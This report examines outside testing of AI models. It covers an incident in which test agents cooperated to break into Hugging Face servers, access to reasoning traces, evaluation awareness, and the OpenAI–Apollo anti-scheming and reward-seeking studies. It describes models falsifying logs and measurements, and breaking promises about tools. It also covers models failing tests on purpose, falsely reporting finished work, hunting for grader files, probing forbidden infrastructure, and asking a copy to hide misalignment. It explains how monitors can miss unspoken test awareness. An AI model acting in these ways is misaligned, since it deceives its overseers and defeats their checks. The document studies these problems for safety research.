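These were capability tests, in which each agent had to break into a piece of test software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were impossible. On 8 July, stuck agents found a new way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test would score them. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI's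 security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, about a week after the main intrusion.

A pre-release test would have missed this because OpenAI was not planning a release. An outside evaluator would also have struggled to reproduce the conditions that led to the attack. More than a thousand agents shared the same internal service, many were working on tasks they could not solve, and OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses in its products.

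The missing safeguards made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on these tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs in the internal set-up and 0.1 per cent in the product. An evaluator needs 29 runs of the internal version to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour, but about 3,000 runs of the product. Testing the product is the right way to estimate the risk to users, but it can make the risk inside the company very hard to detect.

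GPT-5.6 Sol, which Apollo had tested for OpenAI's system card of 9 July, also took part in the incident. Inside OpenAI, agents running on Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Apollo's assessment compared Sol with other models and concerned catastrophic scheming, so this does not contradict it. Sol's part in the attack was also smaller than the research model's. Still, anyone who relied on the system card would have had little warning of how Sol would behave in OpenAI's test environment that month.

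It is less clear that earlier testing by outsiders would have prevented the attack. OpenAI later found that agents had become more likely to probe forbidden infrastructure and to communicate without permission during a training run that contributed to the research model. An evaluator comparing snapshots from that run might have spotted the trend, but only by testing for those behaviours. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May but did not grasp their importance. OpenAI calculates that its existing system for monitoring reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had covered these evaluations. The incident is strong evidence that testing only the final version is not enough, but weaker evidence for Apollo's proposal to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Apollo has a stake in that proposal because it has been working to become such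 an evaluator.

### What final-version tests still catch

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) provides a way to sort the risks. It lists four claims that a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong evaluations suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
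- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect reasoning about it.

Tests of the final version provide direct evidence for or against the claim about propensity. They can also provide some evidence about detection if the evaluator sees the reasoning traces. They show very little about what training encouraged or what the model did inside the company.

The released version's propensities matter a great deal to the public. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes how GPT-5, tested before its release, gave auditors falsified measurements and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. It behaved this way less often than the earlier o3, but people who use a model for real work need to know that it sometimes does. Only a test of the release version can confirm that a late fix worked, as the Opus 4 case shows,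 or that the filters and system prompt work as intended.

Late changes to a model can make findings from an early snapshot out of date, as happened with Apollo's advice on Opus 4. This is not a problem when the developer's staff are already using the snapshot, because the findings then describe a model in use, whether or not they carry over to a later one.

Repeated testing would cover more of these risks than a single test at either end. The UK AI Security Institute describes a schedule that includes testing when a model in training surpasses the best previous one, and again after significant updates such as new tools. Failures found during internal use can also become tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused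 access, built new evaluations from those failures, and improved the model's training and monitoring before letting staff use it again.

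## Access to reasoning traces, model internals and training information

Evaluators' conclusions depend on how much they can see besides the model's answers. The reasoning trace is usually the most valuable addition. It matters more for propensity tests than for capability tests, because the evaluator has to find out why the model acted as it did. A capability test needs little more than a score, provided the model is trying.

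Suppose the tree-planting charity's agent answers 90 of 100 arithmetic questions correctly without the memo and 80 with it. The drop suggests that about 10 of the 20 wrong answers were deliberate, but the answers don't show which 10. If the agent writes in its reasoning trace that the correct product is 408 and that it will enter 398 to stay in service, the evaluator knows that this error was deliberate.

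Apollo used traces this way when it tested GPT-5, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. It ran more than 4,600 samples and found deceptive actions in about 4 per cent of them. The traces showed deceptive reasoning before the covert actions, so these were not simple errors. In a test that pressured the model to falsify a log, it did so 3.4 per cent of the time with a weak goal and 20.7 per cent with a strong one. In the traces, it often cited the strong goal as its justification, which helped explain the higher rate.

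Evaluators also need traces to detect cheating on capability tests. METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours, counting cheating as failure. Counting it as success would raise the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. When METR tested GPT-5 a year earlier, an AI reviewer caught many cases of cheating by reading the traces, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

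A trace is good evidence only if it reflects what the model is doing. METR studied this in 2025 by giving models clues to questions they could not feasibly answer otherwise. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* also suggests that traces can be good evidence, since a model that cannot easily control its reasoning text will have difficulty faking an innocent trace.

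Reasoning traces may become less useful to evaluators. TNW (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. Training can also teach a model to write more innocent-looking traces. Anthropic says it did not train Claude Opus 4.5 on its chain of thought, but an evaluator cannot confirm such a claim by reading the traces.

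### Who has seen raw traces

A raw reasoning trace is everything the model wrote before its answer. A summary, usually written by another model, gives the main points and may omit a passing remark that the task looks like a test. An evaluator who has neither can only infer the model's motives from its behaviour.

Most of the public record for 2025 and 2026 concerns OpenAI. The table shows the access companies gave Apollo and METR in the best-documented cases. "API" means the interface programs use to query a model.

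| Date | Developer and model | Evaluator | Access to reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | Apollo | Internal traces, with limits on the volume of requests |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Apollo | Internal traces, with limits on the volume of requests |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | METR | Traces in some assessments |
| November 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Traces, in a form METR did not specify |
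| February to March 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, most capable internal models | METR | Raw traces |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Raw traces through the API |

The clearest evidence that Google and Anthropic have shared reasoning traces with outside evaluators comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside four companies. Each participant gave METR raw traces from its most capable internal model, along with a wide range of non-public information. Apollo also saw enough of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning in January 2026 to notice frequent remarks about being tested.

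In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that several outside organisations had received direct access to chains of thought while testing its models. Two months later, Brundage and colleagues gave the impression that evaluators rarely if ever get such access, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's account. They wrote that deeper access, including to chains of thought, had been tested in a small but growing number of collaborations with government institutes.

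Both accounts are largely right, because they describe different groups. OpenAI was describing a few chosen partners, two of which, Apollo and METR, are named in its GPT-5 system card. Brundage and colleagues were describing everyone who tests frontier models, most of whom get no special access. Their summary understates the access private evaluators had received, since neither Apollo nor METR is a government institute. OpenAI's phrase "direct chain-of-thought access" sounds more generous than the terms in the table, which limited Apollo's requests and gave METR traces in only some assessments. By mid-2026, it was still normal for outside evaluators to lack trace access, though no longer for METR.

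### How awareness distorts a measured rate

Traces also let an evaluator estimate how often a model recognises a test. Let *a* be the share of runs in which it does, *u* its rate of misbehaviour when unaware, and *v* its rate when aware. Then

observed rate = (1 − *a*)*u* + *av*

Suppose the evaluator observes misbehaviour in 1 per cent of runs, and the model recognised the test in half of all runs and never misbehaved in those. The misbehaviour rate in runs where the model did not recognise the test is then 0.01 / 0.5, or 2 per cent. If the model had recognised the test in 90 per cent of runs, that rate would be 10 per cent.

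Without traces, the evaluator has no good way to estimate *a*. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it is aware, an observed rate of 1 per cent is consistent with any unaware rate from 1 per cent (if the model never recognises the test) to 100 per cent (if it recognises the test in 99 runs out of 100). Similarly, if the model was aware in half of 200 clean runs, only the other 100 are evidence about its unaware behaviour, and the highest plausible unaware rate rises from 1.5 to 3 per cent.

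Real models sometimes misbehave when they suspect a test. Apollo found that GPT-5 mentioned evaluation less often in the transcripts where it took covert action, as one would expect if awareness improves its behaviour. But it often schemed even after considering that it might be in a test, so *v* was above zero. In the example with half the runs aware, a *v* of 0.5 per cent would make the unaware rate 1.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

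Comparing runs in which a model seems aware of being tested with runs in which it doesn't has another weakness. An unconvincing scenario may both reveal the test and give the model less reason to misbehave, so behavior could differ between the two groups even if awareness had no effect. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo tested whether awareness itself had an effect by adding remarks about evaluation to a model's reasoning traces and removing them.

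The estimate of *a* also depends on what counts as awareness. Apollo used a broad and a strict definition for GPT-5, and another AI model did the grading. METR ran an automated monitor over 789 of its GPT-5 runs and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. People who read the traces, however, found the model reasoning about being tested and sometimes changing its approach to suit the kind of evaluation. GPT-5 named the exact METR task it was working on in one run, but guessed the wrong evaluator in others.

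A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Suppose traces show awareness in 20 per cent of runs, and the model silently recognises the test in another 30 per cent. If it misbehaves in 1 per cent of all runs, and only when unaware, an evaluator who uses the traces to exclude aware runs will estimate that it misbehaves in 1.25 per cent of unaware runs. The true rate is 2 per cent.

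### METR's assurances from OpenAI

An evaluator that cannot check something itself can ask the developer about it. METR did this with GPT-5, using what it called an assurance checklist. It wanted to know whether the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or survive and spread on its own. METR listed three assumptions that its assessment needed, and OpenAI answered each with specific statements. The GPT-5 system card summarises them:

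| What METR needed to be true | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not rewarded GPT-5 for hiding relevant information or otherwise making METR's results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces |
| GPT-5's abilities to underperform on purpose and sabotage research were not a large jump over existing models | The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend in training compute. OpenAI had no particular reason to think the traces were harder to monitor than METR would assume |
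| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance |

METR's tests showed capabilities far below those the dangerous scenarios would require. However, METR had not used rigorous countermeasures against deliberate underperformance, so a capable enough model could have faked those results. The reasoning traces contained little sign of faking, but they would be poor evidence if training had taught the model to conceal its reasoning. METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that this had not happened. METR judged that successful faking would have required an unlikely leap in ability or a change in how faithfully the traces reflect the model's reasoning. It ruled out such a leap partly because of OpenAI's answers.

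METR said the background information gave it much higher confidence than it had in earlier pre-release evaluations. Three months later, in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR was more explicit about the limits, writing that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and was assuming they were true. It also obtained new assurances that OpenAI was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

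Written assurances are more useful than none, because a company that puts a specific false statement in writing risks being contradicted later by its own staff. Honest mistakes are probably the bigger problem. For example, Anthropic could have sincerely given an evaluator a false answer before it discovered the dataset missing from Claude Opus 4's training. The wording of an assurance also matters, because a model under no *direct* pressure to hide its reasoning could still learn to do so indirectly, such as when rewards for reassuring answers also affect how it reasons. The public report omits the checklist's exact language, so readers cannot judge how precisely METR phrased its questions. It also omits some longer trace extracts. Sato, commenting for METR on LessWrong, said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

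Developers have since given METR more than a checklist. Anthropic sent METR a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's review of one section of an Anthropic risk report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire and described incidents from inside the company, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

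METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared this behaviour, since monitoring that catches overt misconduct should also catch worse tendencies. It said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot determine whether such a model behaves better or has learned to hide its misbehaviour, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

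METR has proposed access for investigating incidents, some of which would let evaluators check training for themselves. As The Decoder reported, investigators could run an AI classifier over the training data to count how often similar misbehaviour occurred during training. They could also remove part of the data, train again and see whether the behaviour changes. The count would test an assurance about training pressure fairly directly. Retraining could show cause and effect, but it requires the developer's computing power as well as its data. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

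### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that outside evaluators now need to see these numbers because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and do not always write that they have noticed.

Researchers can read activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell apart the activations a model produces on contrasting prompts, such as those that look like tests and those that look like ordinary use. They then apply the probe to new runs. Anthropic used probes on Claude Mythos Preview, together with a tool that turns activations into text, and found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5 per cent, against 0.8 per cent for awareness the model put into words. With natural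 language autoencoders, a related method of describing activations in words, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16 per cent of the time when the model had not mentioned it.

Awareness at these rates would not change most results much. Even if the two Mythos rates describe separate runs, they add up to only 7.3 per cent. If a model behaved perfectly whenever it was aware and misbehaved in 1 per cent of all runs, it would misbehave in about 1.08 per cent of the runs where it was unaware, or 1.19 per cent if it was aware in 16 per cent of runs. The problem would be serious if a model recognised nearly every test but hardly ever mentioned it, and an evaluator with only traces could not distinguish that model from one that is rarely aware.

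Researchers can also change a model's activations, which is known as steering. Anthropic suppressed activity associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so that the models would respond to the test more as they would to real use, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. In terms of the formula, steering is meant to move *a* towards zero so that the evaluator can measure *u* directly.

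Apollo wants evaluators to have, at minimum, raw reasoning traces, activations, the ability to train the model further, versions with fewer safeguards, and the relevant tools. If a developer uses steering in its own tests, Apollo says outside evaluators should have an equivalent. The developer could provide this without handing over the weights by running the steered model on its own servers. More generally, Apollo proposes that external evaluators get the same kinds of access that internal ones used, unless the developer can show that they do not need it.

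Developers were far from this in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, asked companies that year about the deepest access they had given outside testers before a release. OpenAI reported giving access to helpful-only models, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported giving access to a model without safety filters. Neither company chose the survey's options for further training or direct access to activations or weights.

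The internal measurements are still hard to interpret. A probe might respond to something that often accompanies tests, such as unusually tidy files, rather than to the model's recognition that it is being tested. Nobody knows the true rate of unspoken awareness, so probes can't be calibrated against it. Steering may disturb more than awareness, so an evaluator would at least need to compare its effects with those of suppressing some unrelated activity of the same strength. Apollo argues that training hides awareness less easily in a model's activations than in its words. This is plausible, but Apollo's post includes no experiment that shows it.

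For now, these methods can show that counting spoken awareness underestimates how often models are aware, but they don't justify treating any single percentage as precise.

The argument for parity does not depend on that precision, though. Anthropic has used these measurements as evidence about its own models, and outsiders have so far had to accept the results without verifying them.

### What developers can learn from the tests

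Information also flows from evaluators to developers. When an evaluator tests a model through an API, every scenario passes through the developer's servers, and the developer may keep a copy. The charity's files and the memo about withdrawing high scorers could then end up in the training data of a later model, which might recognise them. This can happen by accident, as when stray experiment transcripts ended up in Claude Opus 4's training data. A developer under pressure could also study the logged scenarios and train its next model to pass them.

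The usual protection is zero data retention, in which the developer processes each request but does not store the prompt or the answer. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said it offers this on request when technically feasible, which is not always the case for new models before release. Zhipu AI said it would ask evaluators whether it could keep records. The question did not apply to xAI, which had commissioned no outside testing of the relevant model.

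OpenAI's exception comes at an awkward time, because evaluators often use a new scenario for the first time in a pre-release test. Even for zero-retention customers, OpenAI screens requests for biological and chemical risks, according to its GPT-5 system card. Evaluators also have no easy way to confirm that a developer has deleted their data.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, treat this as one half of a larger problem. Each side has information it wants to keep private, *P*, and information it requires from the other, *R*. With *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator, a mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

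*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub>

Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4 fits the definition, since Apollo lacked details of the training and Anthropic lacked details of the tests. Bucknall and colleagues find that the evaluator's privacy is rarely considered in existing arrangements for outside access. They give the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark whose organisers tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

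The paper explores cryptography and specialised hardware as solutions. In principle, secure hardware could run an evaluator's private test on a developer's private model and release only the results. This would suit tests with fixed questions and automatic scoring, but it suits propensity testing less well because evaluators need to read transcripts and design follow-up experiments, and the developer needs to see what went wrong to fix it.

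### Why developers hide traces

Developers worry about theft, and about rivals training models on raw traces to copy abilities that were expensive to develop. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of outside access, including capability reconstruction, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. The paper, which had Google's support and drew on workshops with evaluators and AI companies, describes a standoff in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators lack the information they need.

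Preventing copying is a good reason to hide traces from the public but a weaker reason to hide them from an evaluator, because a contract can forbid the evaluator from sharing them or training on them, and the developer can cap how many the evaluator sees. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends limits on both time and volume, and cites Apollo's access to o3 and o4-mini as a precedent. However, a tight cap also reduces the number of runs in which the evaluator can look for rare behaviour.

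The security concern is harder to answer because contracts do not prevent theft. METR (2026) classifies hidden traces as sensitive, one level below its most closely guarded material, which includes details of training and internal incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, attackers who may have been seeking access to frontier models probed METR's systems. During the same period, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer exposed a database that mistakenly contained some sensitive model outputs. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never found it.

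These incidents show that an evaluator can be a weak point even when it takes security seriously. They are a better argument for stricter protection than for refusing access. The four companies in METR's pilot judged the risk of sharing raw traces acceptable, and OpenAI shared them again for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the month after the second incident.

Activations and weights require more caution than reasoning traces, because a thief could use them to reconstruct or run the model. Apollo suggests using isolated environments for work with activations and weights. If the developer hosts these environments, its model is safer from theft, but the developer may also be able to watch every test the evaluator runs.

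## The 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research

Apollo has also read OpenAI's raw traces as a research partner. For about six months, its staff had access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini while the two organisations studied whether a developer can train a model not to scheme. They published the results on 17 September 2025. The question is difficult because a model that has learned to hide its scheming looks the same from the outside as one that has stopped.

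Unlike a pre-release tester, Apollo helped build a safety method and then judged how well it worked, as co-author with OpenAI, which owned the models.

### How the researchers trained and tested the models

The researchers used deliberative alignment, a technique OpenAI had introduced the year before, in which a model learns to reason about written rules before it acts. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives a short version of the rules, which ban covert actions and strategic deception and require the model to report violations. If the model cannot do a task within the rules, it should refuse and tell a human. If it is unsure whether an action breaks a rule, it should assume the action does.

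Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, explained the training in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025). It had four steps:

1. Give the model the rules together with a scenario, and record its reasoning and actions.
2. Keep only the runs in which the model behaved well and gave the rules as its reason.
3. Train the model on those runs with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it has to remember them.
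4. Use reinforcement learning on similar scenarios, rewarding the model's actions and ignoring its reasoning.

The last step does not use the reasoning, to avoid teaching the model to write innocent-looking traces. The third step, however, trains the model on reasoning, and Hobbhahn acknowledged that this puts some pressure on the traces.

In the original training scenarios, the model always had a task that it could complete only by secretly breaking a rule. Since a model could get a perfect score on these scenarios by refusing every task, the researchers added nearly identical ones that had an honest solution.

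The tests covered much more, with 26 evaluations spanning more than 180 environments. According to OpenAI, different researchers built them independently of the training scenarios. In one, the model had to compress a file by an impossible amount, and the researchers checked whether it claimed success. In another, it had to work through a checklist of 100 items by hand. Hobbhahn told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that models often did about ten and reported that they had finished.

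Some evaluations gave the model a goal that covert action would serve. Others gave it no such goal, so any covert action came from preferences acquired in training. In one of these, o3 had to grade a transcript in which it had deliberately failed a test, and learned that the company would not deploy it if anyone discovered the deliberate failure. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that, in rare cases, o3 believed the developers' claim that nobody could check its reasoning and then graded the transcript falsely.

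The researchers counted covert actions conservatively. They first flagged runs based on the model's actions. Six Apollo staff then spent several days reading the traces of the flagged runs and kept only the runs in which the model clearly reasoned its way to the deception. Hobbhahn estimated that a looser count would roughly double the rates.

The paper's first author, Bronson Schoen, works at Apollo, and its second, Jenny Nitishinskaya, works at OpenAI. OpenAI led most of the training and provided the infrastructure. Apollo built training environments, connected its tools to OpenAI's systems, and led the evaluations and the analysis. Both teams had the training and test data. Apollo therefore had far more control over the results than it has in a three-day test before a release, but it was also evaluating a method it had helped develop.

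### What they found

| Share of test runs | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model took a covert action | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Model wrote that it was being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about thirty times rarer in both models, even though the training had covered only one kind. In the remaining cases, the models sometimes ignored the rules and sometimes cited them and lied anyway. Very rarely, they made up a rule that allowed the lie.

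The models mentioned being tested more often after training, as the second row of the table shows, which may explain part of this improvement but not all of it. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5 per cent of runs. Even if all of those runs would otherwise have ended in a covert action, that would account for only 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall. For o4-mini, the same assumption would account for 5.5 of 8.4 points. Awareness that the models did not put into words could explain more, but these figures don't measure it.

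The counting method may also exaggerate the improvement. A covert action counted only if the trace clearly showed deceptive reasoning, and the third training step taught the models to write traces that cite the rules. If this made the traces less likely to reveal deceptive reasoning, the count would have fallen even if the models acted covertly just as often. Comparing actions alone avoids this problem but includes cases where the model was merely confused.

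Anti-scheming training reduced deception less in a test closer to ordinary use, which is probably the study's most relevant result for people who use ChatGPT at work. OpenAI's internal Chat Deception evaluation uses conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic and might lead a model to deceive, for instance by falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code. The training reduced deception there from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent, a fall of about 55 per cent, compared with 97 per cent in the main tests. OpenAI cautions that these figures are not directly comparable because the measurement methods differ. It does not fully understand why the fall was not larger, but suggests that awareness of being tested may be part of the reason.

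Two further experiments tested how robust the anti-scheming training was. In the first, the researchers taught o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, which they called GPT-5 for realism, and then applied the training. The model mostly stopped sabotaging in secret. It sometimes sabotaged GPT-5 openly, and occasionally emailed people afterwards to tell them. With more effort, the researchers still found cases where it pursued the goal covertly. They had not taught the model to resist the anti-scheming training, as a real schemer might. Apollo Research describes this harder case as important future work.

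In the second, they gave the trained o4-mini further training on tasks such as coding, using more than 100 times as much computing power as the anti-scheming training had. Covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, still far below the original 8.7. The model cited the rules in 65.8 per cent of runs, down from 81.5, and began to treat them a little more like suggestions.

The most worrying result came from a different training run, which used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. OpenAI gave Apollo an early and a late snapshot from this run. The share of test runs in which the model said it was being tested rose from 2.0 per cent in the early snapshot to 20.6 per cent in the late one. Apollo counted only clear statements that the model was in a test of its alignment or honesty, and ignored vaguer remarks about simulations. By comparison, anti-scheming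 training had raised awareness of being tested by a few percentage points. In some environments, the late snapshot searched the files for whatever would grade it before looking at the task.

### Adding and removing awareness in the traces

As with GPT-5, comparing aware and unaware runs could not show cause and effect, so the researchers edited o3's traces.

The researchers first took traces in which o3 had written that it was being tested, removed those remarks, and had the model regenerate its reasoning until no sign of awareness was left. The rate of covert actions rose from 13 to 24 per cent, according to Hobbhahn's talk. They then inserted remarks about testing into traces that had none and let the model continue. The rate fell from 24 to 18 per cent.

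Each comparison keeps the scenario the same and changes only the reasoning, so differences in realism between scenarios cannot explain the result. Disruption from the editing is also an unlikely explanation, because one kind of edit raised the rate and the other lowered it. This is good evidence that o3 behaved better partly because it thought it was in a test.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the size of the effect. Removing awareness changed the rate of covert action by 11 points, while adding it changed the rate by only 6. A conclusion the model reached itself may influence it more than an inserted sentence. Removing the remarks may also remove nearby reasoning, such as thoughts about getting caught, that restrains the model for other reasons. Awareness did not fully prevent covert action, since o3 still acted covertly in 18 per cent of runs after reading that it was in a test.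 The percentages describe the runs chosen for editing and don't measure how much of the thirtyfold improvement came from awareness.

### What only a partner could do, and what the partnership fixed

At least four parts of the study required OpenAI's cooperation:

- **Training o3 and o4-mini on the rules.** The second training step selects runs by their reasoning, which OpenAI hides from the public.
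- **Counting covert actions.** Someone with the same scenarios but only the public models could flag suspicious actions, but could not confirm them as the researchers did.
- **Editing traces.** This requires control over the hidden reasoning while the model is still working.
- **Comparing snapshots.** OpenAI had not released the two snapshots in which awareness rose tenfold.

The partnership also narrowed what the researchers could study. They trained two models, both OpenAI's, using OpenAI's training method. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok 4 for covert actions and found some, but did not train these models. Apollo's limited access to the traces ended with the project.

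Outsiders can read the paper and a website with sample transcripts. They can judge whether particular examples look deceptive, but they cannot tell how typical the examples are because they did not choose them. The least flattering comparison in the study is also one of the hardest to check because it uses Chat Deception, an internal dataset.

Even Apollo had to guess at some of the causes. Hobbhahn said he did not know how OpenAI had set up the training run in which awareness rose. He speculated that some tasks had accidentally left grading files where the model could find them, which would have rewarded it for looking. The traces also contained many odd words, such as "disclaim" and "vantage", and some were extremely long, with the longest about the length of *Macbeth*. He suspected that a penalty on long reasoning had produced the compressed style, but could not confirm it. An evaluator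 with full training records could have checked both guesses.

### The 2026 work on metagaming

In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed up on the rise in awareness in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning beyond the scenario's own story about how someone will grade or monitor the model. The term is broader than evaluation awareness because it includes a model following an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying, whether or not it thinks it is in a test.

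The researchers found that the model's statements about alignment tests rose only in alignment tests and stayed at zero in capability tests, while metagaming rose in both. Longer reasoning did not explain this, because in one environment metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning traces barely changed. The model's incentives did affect how often it talked about evaluation. This talk increased over the course of training when the researchers told the model that a high score would block its deployment, but not when they told it that a low score would.

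The post that OpenAI published also compares the end of this training with the o3 that the public used:

| Environment | Metagaming, late snapshot | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late snapshot | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying safety logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Failing a test on purpose, with no goal given | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

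The first row may show that OpenAI's later training succeeded, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had learned better reasons for behaving well or had just stopped writing down its metagaming. The second row is embarrassing for OpenAI, since the model it released failed tests on purpose about six times as often as the snapshot that had received no safety training.

Metagaming also appeared in real use, though rarely. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, data that only OpenAI can supply.

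The 2026 post also corrected an impression left by the 2025 study. Apollo Research had described the run in which awareness rose tenfold as "experimental", and Hobbhahn had told his audience that it involved a different model, which OpenAI did not intend to deploy. According to the post, the run was part of o3's own training, before any safety training. The earlier descriptions may have been accurate in a narrow sense, because OpenAI never released those snapshots. But readers could reasonably have thought that the finding came from a side experiment rather than from the training of a widely used product. The vaguer label may have been a condition of publication or just shorthand, but either way the public learned an important fact about the result six months late.

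*Models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade*, a post on LessWrong, disputes the researchers' view that the transcripts published with the study show metagaming. The traces are open to interpretation, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that they often could not say whether the late snapshot believed it was in training or in a test. The critic could examine the evidence only because the researchers had released some of it, and could not sample more transcripts to check whether the disputed ones were typical.

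### The 2026 work on reward-seeking

In the next joint paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model behaves well because its developers want it to or because it expects a reward. They changed what the model believed its grader wanted and observed whether its behaviour changed to match, rather than relying on what the model writes about its motives.

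To do this, they trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Another learned the reverse. The documents describe only what each side prefers and never show an AI model acting on it, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. If *R* is the rate of some behaviour, then

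gap = *R*(grader wants it, leadership does not) − *R*(leadership wants it, grader does not)

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over everyone else's. The documents have to make these preferences conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that everyone else likes it too. Even a well-meaning model would then change its behaviour.

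The researchers then placed the copies in a scenario where the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needs the tool to finish its work. A late snapshot from o3's capability training broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent, a gap of 16 points. A second scenario about falsified logs showed the same pattern.

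They also tested four snapshots on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, training 36 copies of each. The models' tendency to side with the grader grew over the run, while their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little. The trend was strong in some coding tests and weak or uncertain in others.

This is more persuasive than evidence from traces alone, because a model cannot hide its motive just by leaving it out of its reasoning. The method still has weaknesses, several of which Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. The o3 results come from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents might change a model in unintended ways. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably, so a negative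 result on a new model would be hard to interpret. As a check, they applied the method to models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

The division of labour resembled that of 2025. Alexander Meinke of Apollo came up with the research direction and supervised the project. Apollo's Axel Højmark ran the main experiments, and Nitishinskaya led the work at OpenAI and did most of the training. So Apollo chose the research question, at least in this project, and OpenAI made it possible to answer for o3.

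### Whether co-authorship affected the findings

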